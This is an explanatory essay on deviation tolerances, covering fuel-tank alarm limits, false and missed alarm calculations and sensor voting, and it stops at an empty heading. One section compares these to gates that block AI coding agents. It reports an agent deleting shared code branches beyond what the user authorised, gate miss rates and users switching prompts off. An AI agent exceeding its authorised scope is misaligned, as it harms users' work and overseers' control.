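# Nuisance trips and missed departures in setting deviation tolerances

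## Deviation tolerances and the two ways they fail

A deviation tolerance is how far a measured quantity or action may depart from what someone approved before it triggers a warning or a halt. Chemical plants set them for pressures, temperatures and liquid levels. Smoke detectors and aircraft warning systems also depend on them, as do the checks that software companies now place on AI agents, programs that carry out computer tasks with little supervision.

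A tolerance that is too tight triggers a warning or halt when nothing needed stopping, while one that is too loose lets a harmful departure through or triggers the warning too late to help. According to NIST, the US standards institute, designers of fire detectors set the threshold above the strongest background signal they expect, then add a margin as a compromise between false alarms and missed fires.

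### One limit on one tank

The Process Safety Leadership Group, a British body of regulators and fuel companies, was formed after the Buncefield depot explosion of 2005. Its *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009) works through the limits for a tank that is 20 metres high and holds about 10,000 cubic metres. The tank's roof floats on the fuel and strikes a steel spar when the fuel reaches 19.5 metres. This is the overfill level, which the fuel must never reach. Fuel arrives at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour, which raises the surface about 4 centimetres a minute.

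The group works down from 19.5 metres, spacing the levels by how far the fuel rises during each response time. The automatic shutoff needs two minutes to stop the flow, and the fuel rises 8 centimetres in that time, so the shutoff acts at 19.42 metres. An operator gets five minutes to respond to an alarm, during which the fuel rises 20 centimetres, so the alarm is set at 19.22 metres. Allowing another five minutes for the ordinary filling controls gives a normal fill level of 19.02 metres.

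Many plants do not set limits this way. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2010) describes projects that switch on every alarm the control system offers and leave the limits at 10, 20, 80 and 90 percent of the instrument's range. If this tank's gauge spans its full height, 90 percent is 18 metres, a metre below the normal fill level. The alarm would sound during every complete filling and stay on while the tank stayed full, so operators would have good reason to ignore it. Even an alarm at the normal fill level would be too tight, since a surge during filling or the expansion of warm fuel could set it off. The group still wants the alarm close to the normal fill level, because every 20 centimetres between them reduces the tank's usable capacity by 100 cubic metres.

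*Safeguards need to work, be strong enough & fast enough!* (2023), from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes the opposite mistake. A team reviewing the hazards of a tank farm asked where the highest level alarm was set, and an engineer said 99 percent of the tank's height. At that setting, a tank could overflow before anyone had time to act on the alarm, and the team stopped the review.

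On the floating-roof tank above, a limit of 99 percent would be 19.8 metres, which is 30 centimetres past the point of damage. On a plain fixed-roof tank of the same size, the Process Safety Leadership Group puts the overfill level at the full 20 metres, so the same limit would leave five minutes at full flow, exactly the time the group allows an operator to respond. Judging whether a limit is tight or loose therefore requires knowing how fast the quantity moves, where harm begins and how long the response takes.

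### Alarms depend on a person

An alarm tells an operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition that needs a timely response. A trip automatically stops a process or puts it in a safe state. Both begin with a sensor and a limit and usually end at a valve or a pump, but an alarm relies on an operator to act in between. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, counts an alarm as protection against a major accident only if the whole loop is there, including the operator's manual response.

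To respond, the operator has to notice the signal, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it before the process passes the point of no return. The Process Safety Leadership Group lists what can slow this down. Other alarms may hide the one that matters. On a well-run site the operator may never have met the situation before, or may need to ask a supervisor. Closing the valve may mean radioing a colleague to walk across the site and turn it by hand.

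A trip skips those steps, so the last limit can be closer to the overfill level. In another of the group's examples, the fuel rises at almost the same speed, but the tank has no automatic shutoff. The company that runs it timed its emergency drills and settled on a cautious response time of ten minutes for all its tanks. The tank's last limit is therefore 40 centimetres below the overfill level, whereas the tank with a trip needed 8.

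People are also less dependable than well-designed automatic protection. Engineers rate a safety function by its probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not act when needed. For an ordinary alarm with a human response, the group lets designers assume a probability no lower than 0.1, or one failure in ten. A designer who wants to claim better reliability must formally assess the human steps. The consultancy exida explains that an alarm can fail through its hardware or software, as a trip can, but also through the behaviour of the person who answers it.

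Trips still involve people. The two minutes allowed for the shutoff include time for an operator to close a second valve if the first fails to shut. People also test and repair trips, and can switch them off.

### An agent working from an approved plan

Similar parts appear when a person approves a plan and an AI agent carries it out. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can propose a plan and then run commands and change files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (side versions of a program's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them. The gate, a check that allows or blocks an agent's action before it runs, is meant to block such a command because the user may have meant only the copies on their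 own machine.

A permission prompt, where the agent waits for a person to click "approve", has the same weakness as an alarm because it works only if somebody pays attention. A gate's block is closer to a trip. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents but only 3 percent of individual permission prompts. The low rejection rate for prompts is partly a good sign, since most of them concern harmless commands. Still, the gap suggests that people read a plan more critically than a prompt that comes after dozens of others, which is a reason to treat the plan as the approved state.

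The comparison with the tank is inexact in two ways. Unlike a fuel level's distance from its limit, a deleted branch's distance from "clean up" cannot be measured, so tolerances for agents are rules about kinds of action and about what the user's words authorised. A block is also a smaller halt, since the agent usually finds a safer way to do the job or asks the user for the go-ahead. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person to approve its actions.

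### Needless halts and missed departures

A nuisance trip is an unnecessary halt caused by faulty equipment or a limit set too tight. A missed departure is a real and harmful deviation that triggers no warning or halt, or triggers one too late. A late alarm counts as a miss because it doesn't leave enough time to respond, such as one minute for a five-minute job.

Engineers also use the narrower term "spurious trip." Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separate three events that plant staff tend to confuse. A spurious operation occurs when one valve closes by itself, a spurious trip when a whole safety function acts without a demand, and a spurious shutdown when the process stops. Their lecture slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list "nuisance trip" and "false trip" among the looser names.

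The narrow term "spurious trip" leaves out an important case, in which the sensor, logic and valve all work but the limit is wrong. If an engineer specifies that the shutoff must act at 18 metres, a halt at 18 metres responds to a specified demand. A strict count of spurious trips will therefore omit it, however pointless the halt was.

Needless halts therefore have two sorts of cause, and they call for different repairs. In one, the reading is false: a gauge sticks at 19.5 metres while the tank is half empty. In the other, the reading is true and the crossing did not matter, as when a surge lifts the fuel to 19.25 metres for a few seconds. Lundteigen and Rausand give a matching pair for flame detectors. A detector may take reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may respond to a real flame from a welder's torch. (They count both as false demands, so even the strict definition takes in some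 true readings.)

Extra sensors help against a stuck gauge but not against the surge, since three working gauges will all show that the fuel reached 19.25 metres. To prevent an alarm during the surge, the engineer has to move the limit or require that the level stay above it for some time before the alarm sounds. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022) also treats the two problems separately, with one requirement that designers prevent inappropriate or unnecessary alerts and another that crews can silence an alert caused by a failure of the alerting function.

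An AI gate can misread what a command does, or read it correctly but apply a rule that is too broad. For example, a rule that blocks installing outside software may apply even when the project's own files already list that software as required. Anthropic handles this case with a written exception, which loosens the tolerance for that case only.

### Rates with different denominators

Percentages given for how often tolerances fail can measure different things. A figure of 0.4 percent could be the false alarm rate of a process limit, which is the share of normal samples during which an alarm stands. Over a year of continuous running, that comes to 35 hours in alarm, which might be one alarm that nobody cleared for a day and a half or 2,100 alarms of a minute each. If 0.4 percent is the chance of a spurious trip in a year, the plant can expect one every 250 years. Anthropic reports 0.4 percent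 as the share of harmless actions that a gate blocks, based on 10,000 actions by its own employees' agents. At that rate, an agent that takes a thousand actions a day will be needlessly blocked about four times a day.

| Published rate | What it is counted against | What a conversion to needless halts per year requires |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of a limit | Normal samples, or time in normal operation | How long each alarm lasts, and whether it halts anything |
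| Spurious trip rate | Hours or years of operation | The number of safety functions on the site |
| Alarm rate | One operator's hour, or ten minutes | The share of alarms that were needless, and the share that led to a halt |
| False positive rate of a gate | Harmless actions | The number of harmless actions in a year |
| Share of sessions with a block | Sessions | Blocks per session, and the share that were needless |

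Block rates per session and per action can't be compared directly. Anthropic says that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block. If harmless actions are blocked independently at a rate of 0.4 percent, a session of 26 of them also has about a 10 percent chance of at least one block. The two figures could describe the same gate, but they could also describe quite different ones, because Gusto's 10 percent includes correct blocks and Anthropic does not give the length of the sessions.

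An average alarm rate can hide alarm floods, which are periods when alarms arrive faster than an operator can handle. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* describes a plant that averaged 16.5 alarms an hour, just under an action limit of 18, but plotting the same record over time shows stretches of alarm flood.

Missed departures are easier to compare, since both fields measure them as a share of the occasions when protection was needed. Anthropic's gate let through 17 percent of 52 real actions that went dangerously beyond what the user had authorised. The Process Safety Leadership Group's floor for an ordinary alarm is 10 percent. The first figure is a measurement on a small sample, while the second is a planning convention. Neither accounts for how often protection is needed, and those occasions may be years apart on a tank but hours apart for a busy agent.

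None of these rates measures the share of halts that turn out to be needless, which is what the person at the screen experiences. That share depends on how rare real departures are. Suppose one action in a thousand is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, a gate with Anthropic's two error rates would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. About five blocks in six would be needless, even though the gate wrongly blocks only one harmless action in 250.

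### When a tighter tolerance is less safe

Needless halts, or spurious trips, can endanger people as well as interrupt production. IEC 61508, the international standard for safety electronics, nevertheless classes the faults behind them as "safe failures" because the plant ends up in its safe state. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that frequent spurious trips erode operators' trust in a safety function, which may lead them to bypass it temporarily or permanently. Each trip also forces people to investigate and restart the process, which gives them more chances to make a mistake. Lundteigen and Rausand add that a needless activation can itself be the hazard, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving.

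So when does tightening a tolerance make a system less safe? A rough account of the harm needs four quantities. Let D be the number of real departures in a year and m the chance that one gets through. Let N be the number of needless trips in a year and h the chance that one of them ends in harm, during the restart for instance. Then

harmful events per year ≈ D × m + N × h.

Tightening the limit is supposed to lower m, but it also raises N. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant has one real departure every ten years and misses one in fifty of them. It also has one needless trip every five years, and each needless trip has a one in a thousand chance of causing harm. If every missed departure causes harm, the total is 2.2 harmful events per thousand years. A tighter limit halves the misses but causes two needless trips a year, which raises the total to 3. If operators tire of the trips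 and bypass the function 5 percent of the time, almost 6 percent of real departures get through and the total rises to nearly 8.

The bypass causes most of the damage in that example, and its extent is the quantity an engineer is least able to calculate, because it depends on how people react to repeated needless halts. Bypassing is already common with AI agents. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with the permission prompts switched off, though the figure does not separate users who had grown tired of needless prompts from those who never wanted any.

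## Calculating false and missed alarms for one limit

Sensor readings fluctuate even when nothing in the plant is changing. Because of this noise, some normal readings rise above the limit and cause false alarms, and some readings during a fault fall below it and cause missed alarms. An engineer who knows how widely the readings scatter, both in normal operation and during a fault, can calculate how often each error will happen and how late the alarm will be.

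Adnan, Izadi and Chen (2011), in *Computing Detection Delays in Industrial Alarm Systems*, set out the calculation for the alarm rules common in process plants. The simplest rule is that the alarm stands whenever the latest reading is above the limit. Let p be the chance that a normal reading is above the limit, and q the chance that a faulty reading is below it. Then

false alarm rate = p

missed alarm rate = q.

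Adnan and colleagues count the detection delay in samples. The delay is zero if the first faulty reading raises the alarm, which has probability 1 − q. It is one sample if the first reading falls below the limit and the second does not, which has probability q(1 − q), and so on. Averaging over all the possible delays gives

mean detection delay = q / (1 − q).

Suppose the readings are degrees above a vessel's usual temperature. Normal readings follow a bell curve (Gaussian) with a mean of 0, and faulty readings follow one with a mean of 2. Both have a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of readings lie within one degree of their mean. With the limit at 1, halfway between the means, the false alarm and missed alarm rates are both 15.9 percent. The mean delay in detecting a fault is 0.159 / 0.841, or 0.19 samples. The alarm therefore responds to a fault almost immediately, but it is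 also active for nearly a sixth of normal operation.

### Moving the limit

Raising the limit reduces false alarms and increases missed ones.

| Limit | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Mean delay in samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 2.3% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.19 |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 0.45 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 84.1% | 5.3 |

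Plotting the missed alarm rate against the false alarm rate for every possible limit gives a curve called the receiver operating characteristic. A perfect alarm would sit at the origin, with no errors of either kind. If both errors matter equally, Adnan and colleagues choose the point on the curve nearest the origin, which here corresponds to a limit of 1.

Changing the limit lowers one error rate only by raising the other. This trade-off depends on how far apart the normal and faulty readings are compared with their scatter, so lowering both rates requires better information. A gauge with half the noise would give 2.3 percent for both errors at the same limit, with almost no delay. If no better gauge is available, the usual remedy is to use more than one reading.

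### What a deadband changes

A deadband, h, is the gap between the value that raises an alarm and the value that clears it. *OperAItor* (2026), a design for running chemical plants with language-model agents, uses the standard form, in which a high alarm comes on at the threshold L and clears only when the reading drops below L − h. The deadband is meant to prevent chattering, in which a reading that hovers around the limit repeatedly switches the alarm on and off.

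To calculate its effect, let c be the chance that a normal reading is below the clearing value. Over a long run of normal operation, the alarm must come on as often as it goes off. The share of samples without an alarm, multiplied by p, therefore equals the share with one, multiplied by c, which gives

false alarm rate = p / (p + c).

The missed alarm rate has the same form, q / (q + d), where q is now the chance that a faulty reading is below the clearing value and d is the chance that one is above the raising value. The mean delay is the chance that no alarm is active at the first faulty sample, divided by d.

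If the alarm in the example still comes on above 1 but clears only below 0, the missed alarm rate falls from 15.9 to 2.6 percent. The false alarm rate rises to 24.1 percent because each false alarm lasts longer. During a fault, the alarm comes on about 22 times per thousand samples instead of 133, so the operator gets a much steadier signal. During normal operation, the number falls only from 133 to 120.

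Moving both the value at which the alarm comes on and the value at which it clears works better. If the alarm comes on at 1.5 and clears below 0.5, both error rates are 8.8 percent and the mean delay is 0.42 samples. An engineer who adds a deadband without reconsidering the limit therefore loses much of the benefit.

### What an on-delay changes

An on-delay requires the reading to stay above the limit for a set number of consecutive samples before the alarm comes on. An off-delay requires it to stay below the limit for a set number before the alarm clears. Suppose both delays are three samples.

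Three normal readings in a row above the limit are rare, with a probability of 0.159 cubed, or 0.4 percent. On average it takes 296 samples for such a run to appear. Once the alarm is on, three readings in a row below the limit take only 4.3 samples on average. The alarm therefore stands for 4.3 samples out of every 301, a false alarm rate of 1.4 percent. For n samples to raise the alarm and m to clear it, the two average periods are

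quiet period = (1 + p + … + pⁿ⁻¹) / pⁿ

alarm period = (1 + r + … + rᵐ⁻¹) / rᵐ, where r = 1 − p,

and the false alarm rate is the alarm period divided by the sum of the two. This gives the same answer as the longer derivation by Adnan and colleagues, who model the alarm as a Markov chain, a system whose next state depends only on its present one. The missed alarm rate follows by putting the faulty readings into the same formulas and taking the quiet period's share. Because the example is symmetrical, that is also 1.4 percent.

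Requiring three readings in a row above the limit delays the alarm. Getting three faulty readings in a row above it takes 4.3 samples on average, so the alarm comes 3.3 samples after the first faulty one. Sometimes a normal reading above the limit has already started the run when the fault begins, which lowers the mean delay to 3.0 samples.

| Rule | False alarm rate | Missed alarm rate | Mean delay in samples | Separate false alarms per 1,000 normal samples |
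|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reading above 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.19 | 133 |
| On at 1.5, off below 0.5 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.42 | 61 |
| Two to raise, two to clear | 5.3% | 5.3% | 1.4 | 21 |
| Three to raise, one to clear | 0.4% | 40.4% | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Three to raise, three to clear | 1.4% | 1.4% | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Four to raise, four to clear | 0.3% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 0.5 |

The row with three to raise and one to clear shows why the off-delay matters. A single low reading during a fault cancels the alarm, and it takes another three consecutive high readings to raise it again. The alarm is absent for 40 percent of the fault, even though the first warning comes at nearly the same time.

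Adnan and colleagues base a design procedure on these quantities. In their example, the engineer allows at most 4 percent false alarms, 3 percent missed alarms and six samples of delay, then looks for on-delays that meet all three limits. For the readings used here, an on-delay of three or four samples would meet them. Their faulty readings scatter more widely, and they arrive at four samples, but the table they use contains an error. Its missed alarm rates fit a standard deviation of 2 for the faulty readings, while its delays fit a variance of 2, which is a standard deviation of 1.41. With a standard deviation of 2 in both calculations, the mean delay for a four-sample on-delay would be about 7.1 samples, which exceeds their limit of six.

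The effect of a three-sample delay depends on how often the sensor reports. In the fuel tank described earlier, the level rises about 4 centimetres a minute. During the delay it would rise 12 centimetres if the gauge reports once a minute, but only 2 millimetres if it reports once a second. The 12 centimetres would use up more than half of the 20 centimetres set aside for the operator's response.

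### A missed sample and a missed fault

A missed alarm rate of 1.4 percent means that no alarm is active during 1.4 percent of faulty samples, averaged over a long fault, not that the alarm misses 1.4 percent of faults. Every rule in the table above will eventually detect a fault that lasts long enough.

For safety, it is more useful to measure whether the alarm comes in time. *Sense Less, Miss Less* (2026), a paper on wireless sensing of movement, counts an event as missed if no alarm comes before a deadline, and gives false alarms per minute of event-free time. Applying a deadline to the example changes the comparison. If the alarm must come within the first five faulty samples, the rule that requires three samples to raise the alarm and three to clear it fails for about 19 percent of faults. With a deadline of ten samples, it fails for 2 percent. The plain limit has a far worse missed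 alarm rate, but it misses the five-sample deadline only once in 10,000 faults.

The false alarm rate also depends on whether samples or sensors are counted. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) counts sensors, since the first alarm prompts the network's managers to open a repair ticket. A sensor counts as a false alarm if it signals without a fault or before its fault begins. The same three-sample rule has a false alarm rate of only 1.4 percent per sample, but over a thousand samples it would give a false alarm on about 96 percent of healthy sensors.

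### Readings that are not independent

The gain from an on-delay depends on the assumption that each reading is independent of the one before. Adnan and colleagues also assume that the engineer knows the distributions of both normal and faulty readings. They checked their delay formula against 2,000 simulated runs at each setting and found close agreement. But the simulations met both assumptions, so the check supports the algebra but doesn't show how real plants behave. In his later thesis, *Performance Assessment and Systematic Design of Industrial Alarm Systems* (2013), Adnan calls the assumptions somewhat restrictive but not impractical.

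Successive readings are often not independent, because temperatures and levels change slowly. Suppose a normal reading above the limit has a 70 percent chance of being followed by another. The share of time above the limit stays at 15.9 percent, but the chance that three consecutive readings are all above it becomes 0.159 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 7.8 percent, about 20 times the figure for independent readings. Taking readings more often makes this worse, since three readings within a second may all record the same surge. An on-delay has to last longer than the disturbance, however many readings that takes.

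The share of alarms that a delay would remove varies between real settings. In *An Overview of Industrial Alarm Systems*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2015) examined an alarm on the spread between 54 temperature sensors in a Chinese power station. It went off 105 times in an hour of readings taken every second. No alarm lasted longer than two samples, so an on-delay of three samples would have removed all 105. The gain is much smaller in hospital data. *Classification of Methods to Reduce Clinical Alarm Signals for Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) cites an estimate that a five-second delay would remove 49 percent of alarms in trauma resuscitation.

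Engineers can correct for mild dependence between readings. *A communication-efficient, online changepoint detection method for monitoring distributed sensor networks* (2024) compares raising the thresholds with estimating the noise in a way that allows for the dependence. When each reading carried over a quarter of the previous deviation, the two corrections gave similar false positives and delays in one of the settings tested. For strong dependence, the paper recommends first fitting a model that predicts each reading from the last, then monitoring the prediction errors. Wang and colleagues point out that the formulas linking alarm settings to error rates exist only for independent, identically distributed readings and are difficult to derive under more practical conditions.

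### Faults nobody has recorded

The assumption about faulty readings is harder to meet. Plants accumulate plenty of normal data, but Wang and colleagues report that separate sets of normal and abnormal data are often unavailable. Engineers have to extract them from the historical record, which they can do by hand only for small data sets. The record also contains no data on faults that have never occurred.

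An engineer can still control false alarms without fault data. *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (2026) describes a monitor that calibrates itself on each sensor's readings. It estimates the noise from 300 samples, then runs its detectors for another 300 without raising alarms and estimates the level that their outputs exceed only once in a thousand samples. It sets the threshold at least 25 percent above that level. The margin is prudent because, if the outputs were independent, about three in four calibration runs would contain no value that extreme.

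This procedure does not estimate the missed alarm rate, which depends on the size of a fault that nobody has measured. Suppose the fault in the worked example raises the mean reading to 1 instead of 2. The false alarm rate under the three-sample rule stays at 1.4 percent, but the missed alarm rate rises to 50 percent and the mean delay rises from 3 samples to about 12. Any claimed missed alarm rate therefore needs to state the fault size it assumes.

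Averaging the last three readings also suppresses noise. With independent readings and the limit at 1, it gives false and missed alarm rates of about 4.2 percent each. However, Roohi and Chen note in *Performance Assessment and Design of Quadratic Alarm Filters* that linear filters such as this one detect a change in the mean but not a change in variation. A sensor that starts swinging wildly around its usual value could therefore go unnoticed.

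### Choosing a limit by cost

The two errors are rarely equally bad. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is much worse than stopping the doors for no reason, since people can usually take the stairs.

Motro, Ghosh and Bhat (2017), in *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection*, turn this into a rule. Let P be the probability of a collision given everything the system knows, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed one. Raising the alarm has an expected cost of (1 − P) × F, while staying silent has an expected cost of P × M. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

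P > F / (F + M).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the system should warn whenever the probability of a collision exceeds one in eleven, or about 9 percent.

A temperature reading does not give that probability directly. To get it, Bayes' rule combines the reading with how common faults are. If s is the share of samples that are faulty, the rule becomes: raise the alarm when

(likelihood of the reading in a fault) / (likelihood in normal operation) > (F / M) × (1 − s) / s.

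The left side is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the reading points to a fault. In the worked example it equals e raised to the power 2x − 2, where x is the reading, so the best limit is

1 + ½ ln[(F / M) × (1 − s) / s].

Suppose one sample in a thousand is faulty. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the best limit is 3.3, which misses 90 percent of faulty samples. If a miss costs a hundred times as much, the best limit is 2.15, which misses 56 percent. A limit of 1 is best only if a miss costs about a thousand times as much, which offsets the rarity of faults. If a miss costs ten thousand times as much, the best limit is below the normal mean, and the alarm is on for more than half of normal operation.

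These extreme answers arise partly because the rule judges one noisy reading at a time. An on-delay improves the likelihood ratio by combining several readings. The extreme answers also show how much the rule depends on accurate probabilities. Motro and colleagues prove that an error in the estimated probability can raise the expected cost by as much as the error multiplied by F + M. If a miss costs a thousand times as much as a false alarm, an error of one percentage point can raise the expected cost of a single decision by as much as the cost of about ten false alarms.

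When harm grows over time, a later alarm prevents less of it. Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues (2019), in *Fire Now, Fire Later*, include this effect in a model for business processes, along with the cost of intervening, the extra cost of a needless intervention and the cost of the bad outcome. In one of their cases, the longer the Dutch unemployment agency, UWV, waits to investigate a wrongly paid benefit, the less money it can recover. Even so, when they tuned alarms on real event logs, waiting before raising an alarm led to lower net costs than raising it as soon as the predicted risk crossed the threshold, because early predictions were unstable and the delay filtered out some false alarms. Their result applies where a later intervention can still recover much of the loss, which may not be possible once a tank overflows.

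### Rare faults and many limits

Most alarms can be false when real departures are rare, as with the AI gate described earlier. If the false-alarm and missed-alarm rates are both 1.4 percent and one sample in a thousand is faulty, only about 7 percent of the samples that trigger an alarm are faulty.

Operators respond to alarms rather than individual samples, and the share of alarms that are real may be even lower. If 100,000 samples include one fault lasting 100 samples, there will be roughly 330 separate false alarms for that one fault. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 percent, roughly the share of samples that are faulty, for half of the alarmed samples to be real.

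False alarms also add up across a site. The power station unit studied by Wang and colleagues had alarms on 158 continuously varying measurements. If each behaved like the worked example under the three-sample rule, with a reading every second, at least one false alarm would be active about nine-tenths of the time, assuming errors are independent across measurements. With or without independence, the expected number of new false alarms is 158 × 600 / 301, or about 315 every ten minutes. The unit actually recorded an average of 119 alarms of all kinds every ten minutes during March 2014, including those on 1,784 on/off signals.

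Ten alarms in ten minutes is a common threshold for an alarm flood. To keep false alarms alone below that threshold, the 158 limits in this calculation would need five consecutive samples to raise and clear an alarm, which gives about eight false alarms every ten minutes. The mean detection delay would rise from 3 samples to 7.4. A setting that looks good for one limit can therefore produce far too many false alarms across a whole control room.

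The chance of a false alarm accumulates in the same way when one limit is applied to many readings. *Deciding When to Decide* (2026) uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of checks. To keep the overall chance below 5 percent over a thousand readings, the limit in the worked example would have to be 3.9. A single faulty reading would then have a 3 percent chance of crossing the limit, and the mean delay before detection would be 33 readings.

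### Adding the time when the check is off

All these calculations assume that the alarm or trip is working. If people bypass it for a share b of the time, and it misses a share m of real departures when it is on, then

total share missed = b + (1 − b) × m.

Every departure during a bypass is missed, along with a share m of the rest. This share is measured over whole departures that get no warning or halt in time, not over faulty samples.

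Suppose a tight limit misses 2 percent of departures while switched on, but its needless halts lead people to bypass it 10 percent of the time. Overall, it misses 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.02, or 11.8 percent, of departures. A looser limit misses 6 percent while switched on, but people bypass it 1 percent of the time, so it misses 6.9 percent overall. The looser limit is safer even though it is three times as likely to miss a departure while switched on. The tight limit would be safer only if people bypassed it less than about 5 percent of the time.

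These values are illustrative. An engineer can estimate m from the noise and the assumed fault but has to measure b. Counting bypass hours is an imperfect measure because the formula treats departures as equally likely whether the check is on or off. Operators may bypass a trip during start-up, when changing conditions may make departures more likely. If a check is off for 1 percent of the year but 10 percent of departures happen in that time, b should be 10 percent.

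## Calculating nuisance trips in automatic shutdown systems

The calculations so far assumed equipment that works but gives noisy readings. Equipment also breaks, and an automatic shutdown depends on sensors, a controller that compares their readings with a limit, and valves or other devices that stop the process. Engineers call the whole chain a safety instrumented function. In Ye's example, a pipeline has three pressure transmitters, one controller and two shutdown valves. When at least two transmitters read 48 bar, the controller closes both valves, and either valve alone can stop the flow.

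The function can fail to act when the pressure is too high, or it can close the valves when the pressure is normal. The consultancy Kenexis traces both errors to ordinary faults in *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*. If the ball inside a valve jams against its seat, the valve cannot close, and nobody finds out until a test or an emergency. If the air line that holds the valve open breaks, the valve closes at once and the plant stops. Engineers call the jammed ball a dangerous failure and the broken air line a safe one.

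Designers usually arrange the shutdown circuit so that a loss of power or air causes a shutdown. As a result, many faults that would have disabled the protection cause needless shutdowns instead. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes spurious activation as a side effect of this fail-safe design. This side effect is a reason to calculate the nuisance trip rate along with the probability of failing on demand.

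### One sensor

Suppose a sensor develops undetected dangerous failures at a rate of u a year, and technicians test it every T years. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval. The probability of failure on demand is therefore about

uT / 2.

This approximation works when uT is much less than 1. If the sensor develops safe failures at a rate of s a year and each one causes a trip, the spurious trip rate is s.

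If u = 0.01, s = 0.05 and the sensor is tested yearly, it fails to respond to one demand in 200 and causes a needless trip once every 20 years on average. Testing twice a year would halve the chance of failing on demand and leave this trip rate unchanged. But tests can also cause trips, and *Modelling and Optimization of Safety Instrumented Systems* (Torres-Echeverria, 2009) includes these in its search for good designs and test schedules.

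Some functions also shut the plant down when automatic diagnostics find a dangerous fault, and Ye adds the rate of those faults to s. If diagnostics found 0.02 dangerous faults a year on this sensor, and each led to a shutdown, the trip rate would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 a year.

### Two or three sensors

When a system has more than one sensor, the designer has to decide how many must signal a trip before the system shuts down. This is called voting, and "M out of N" means that at least M of the N sensors must signal a trip.

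In a 1 out of 2 arrangement, protection is lost only if both sensors have failed. At time t after a test, the chance of that is about (ut)², which averages u²T²/3 over the interval. Squaring the single-sensor average would give u²T²/4, which is too low because both sensors' chances of having failed peak together, shortly before the next test. But either sensor can now stop the plant alone, so the trip rate doubles to 2s.

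A 2 out of 2 arrangement needs both sensors to work, so the chance of failing on demand doubles to uT. A spurious trip now requires safe failures in both sensors, the second while the first is being repaired. Either sensor can fail first, so first failures occur at a rate of 2s. The probability that the other sensor fails during the repair time R is about sR, which gives 2s²R spurious trips a year.

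With 2-out-of-3 voting, any two failed sensors disable the function. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of failing on demand is three times u²T²/3, or u²T². For a spurious trip, any of the three sensors can fail first and either of the remaining two can follow, which gives 3s × 2sR, or 6s²R.

These formulas treat the sensors' failures as independent. Engineers account for shared causes with a beta factor, β, the fraction of a sensor's failures whose cause also makes the others fail. In the formulas that require two failures, (1 − β)u and (1 − β)s replace u and s. Shared causes then add βuT/2 to the chance of failing on demand and βs to the trip rate. The table uses the rates above and an eight-hour repair, with β set to either 0 or 5 percent.

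| Voting | Failure on demand, β = 0 | Failure on demand, β = 5% | Spurious trips a year, β = 0 | Spurious trips a year, β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 out of 2 | 0.000033 | 0.00028 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 out of 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000005 | 0.0025 |
| 2 out of 3 | 0.0001 | 0.00034 | 0.000014 | 0.0025 |

The figure of 0.10 for 1 out of 2 is slightly too high when β is 5 percent, because it counts a shared failure once for each sensor. Counting it only once gives (2 − β)s, or 0.0975, a formula that Lundteigen and Rausand also list.

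If spurious trips occur at random at these rates, the chance of at least one in 20 years is 86 percent for the 1 out of 2 arrangement and 5 percent for the 2 out of 3 arrangement.

With two sensors, the designer still trades one error for the other, as when moving a limit. Requiring one vote to trip favours safety, and requiring two favours production. A third sensor makes it possible to reduce both errors. Compared with a single sensor, 2 out of 3 voting cuts failures on demand about 15-fold and spurious trips 20-fold. An M out of N arrangement still works after N − M dangerous failures and tolerates M − 1 safe failures without tripping, so the two tolerances always add up to N − 1. Two sensors can therefore tolerate either one dangerous failure or one safe failure, depending on the voting, while three can tolerate one of each.

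Ye uses this symmetry to derive trip rates from formulas that safety engineers already know. An arrangement that acts when M of N sensors signal avoids a spurious trip only if at least N − M + 1 of them stay quiet. According to Ye, a technical report from the International Society of Automation (ISA), an engineering standards body, gives the wrong trip formula for the 2-out-of-4 arrangement because it misses this conversion.

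The low trip rate for 2 out of 3 also depends on somebody noticing the first failed sensor. If nobody noticed until the yearly test that a sensor was already voting to trip, a second failure before then would stop the plant. The trip rate would rise from 0.0025 to about 0.009 a year, or from once in 400 years to once in 108.

Voting among sensors affects only the trips that the sensors cause. Lundteigen and Rausand add the trip rates of the sensors, the controller and the valves to get the rate for the whole function. Suppose the two valves in Ye's pipeline have the same failure rates as the sensors in the table. Either valve can stop the flow alone, so they form a 1 out of 2 arrangement and contribute 0.10 trips a year, 40 times as many as the three transmitters. An engineer who wanted fewer nuisance trips on that pipeline would have to start with the valves.

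### Causes that the sensors share

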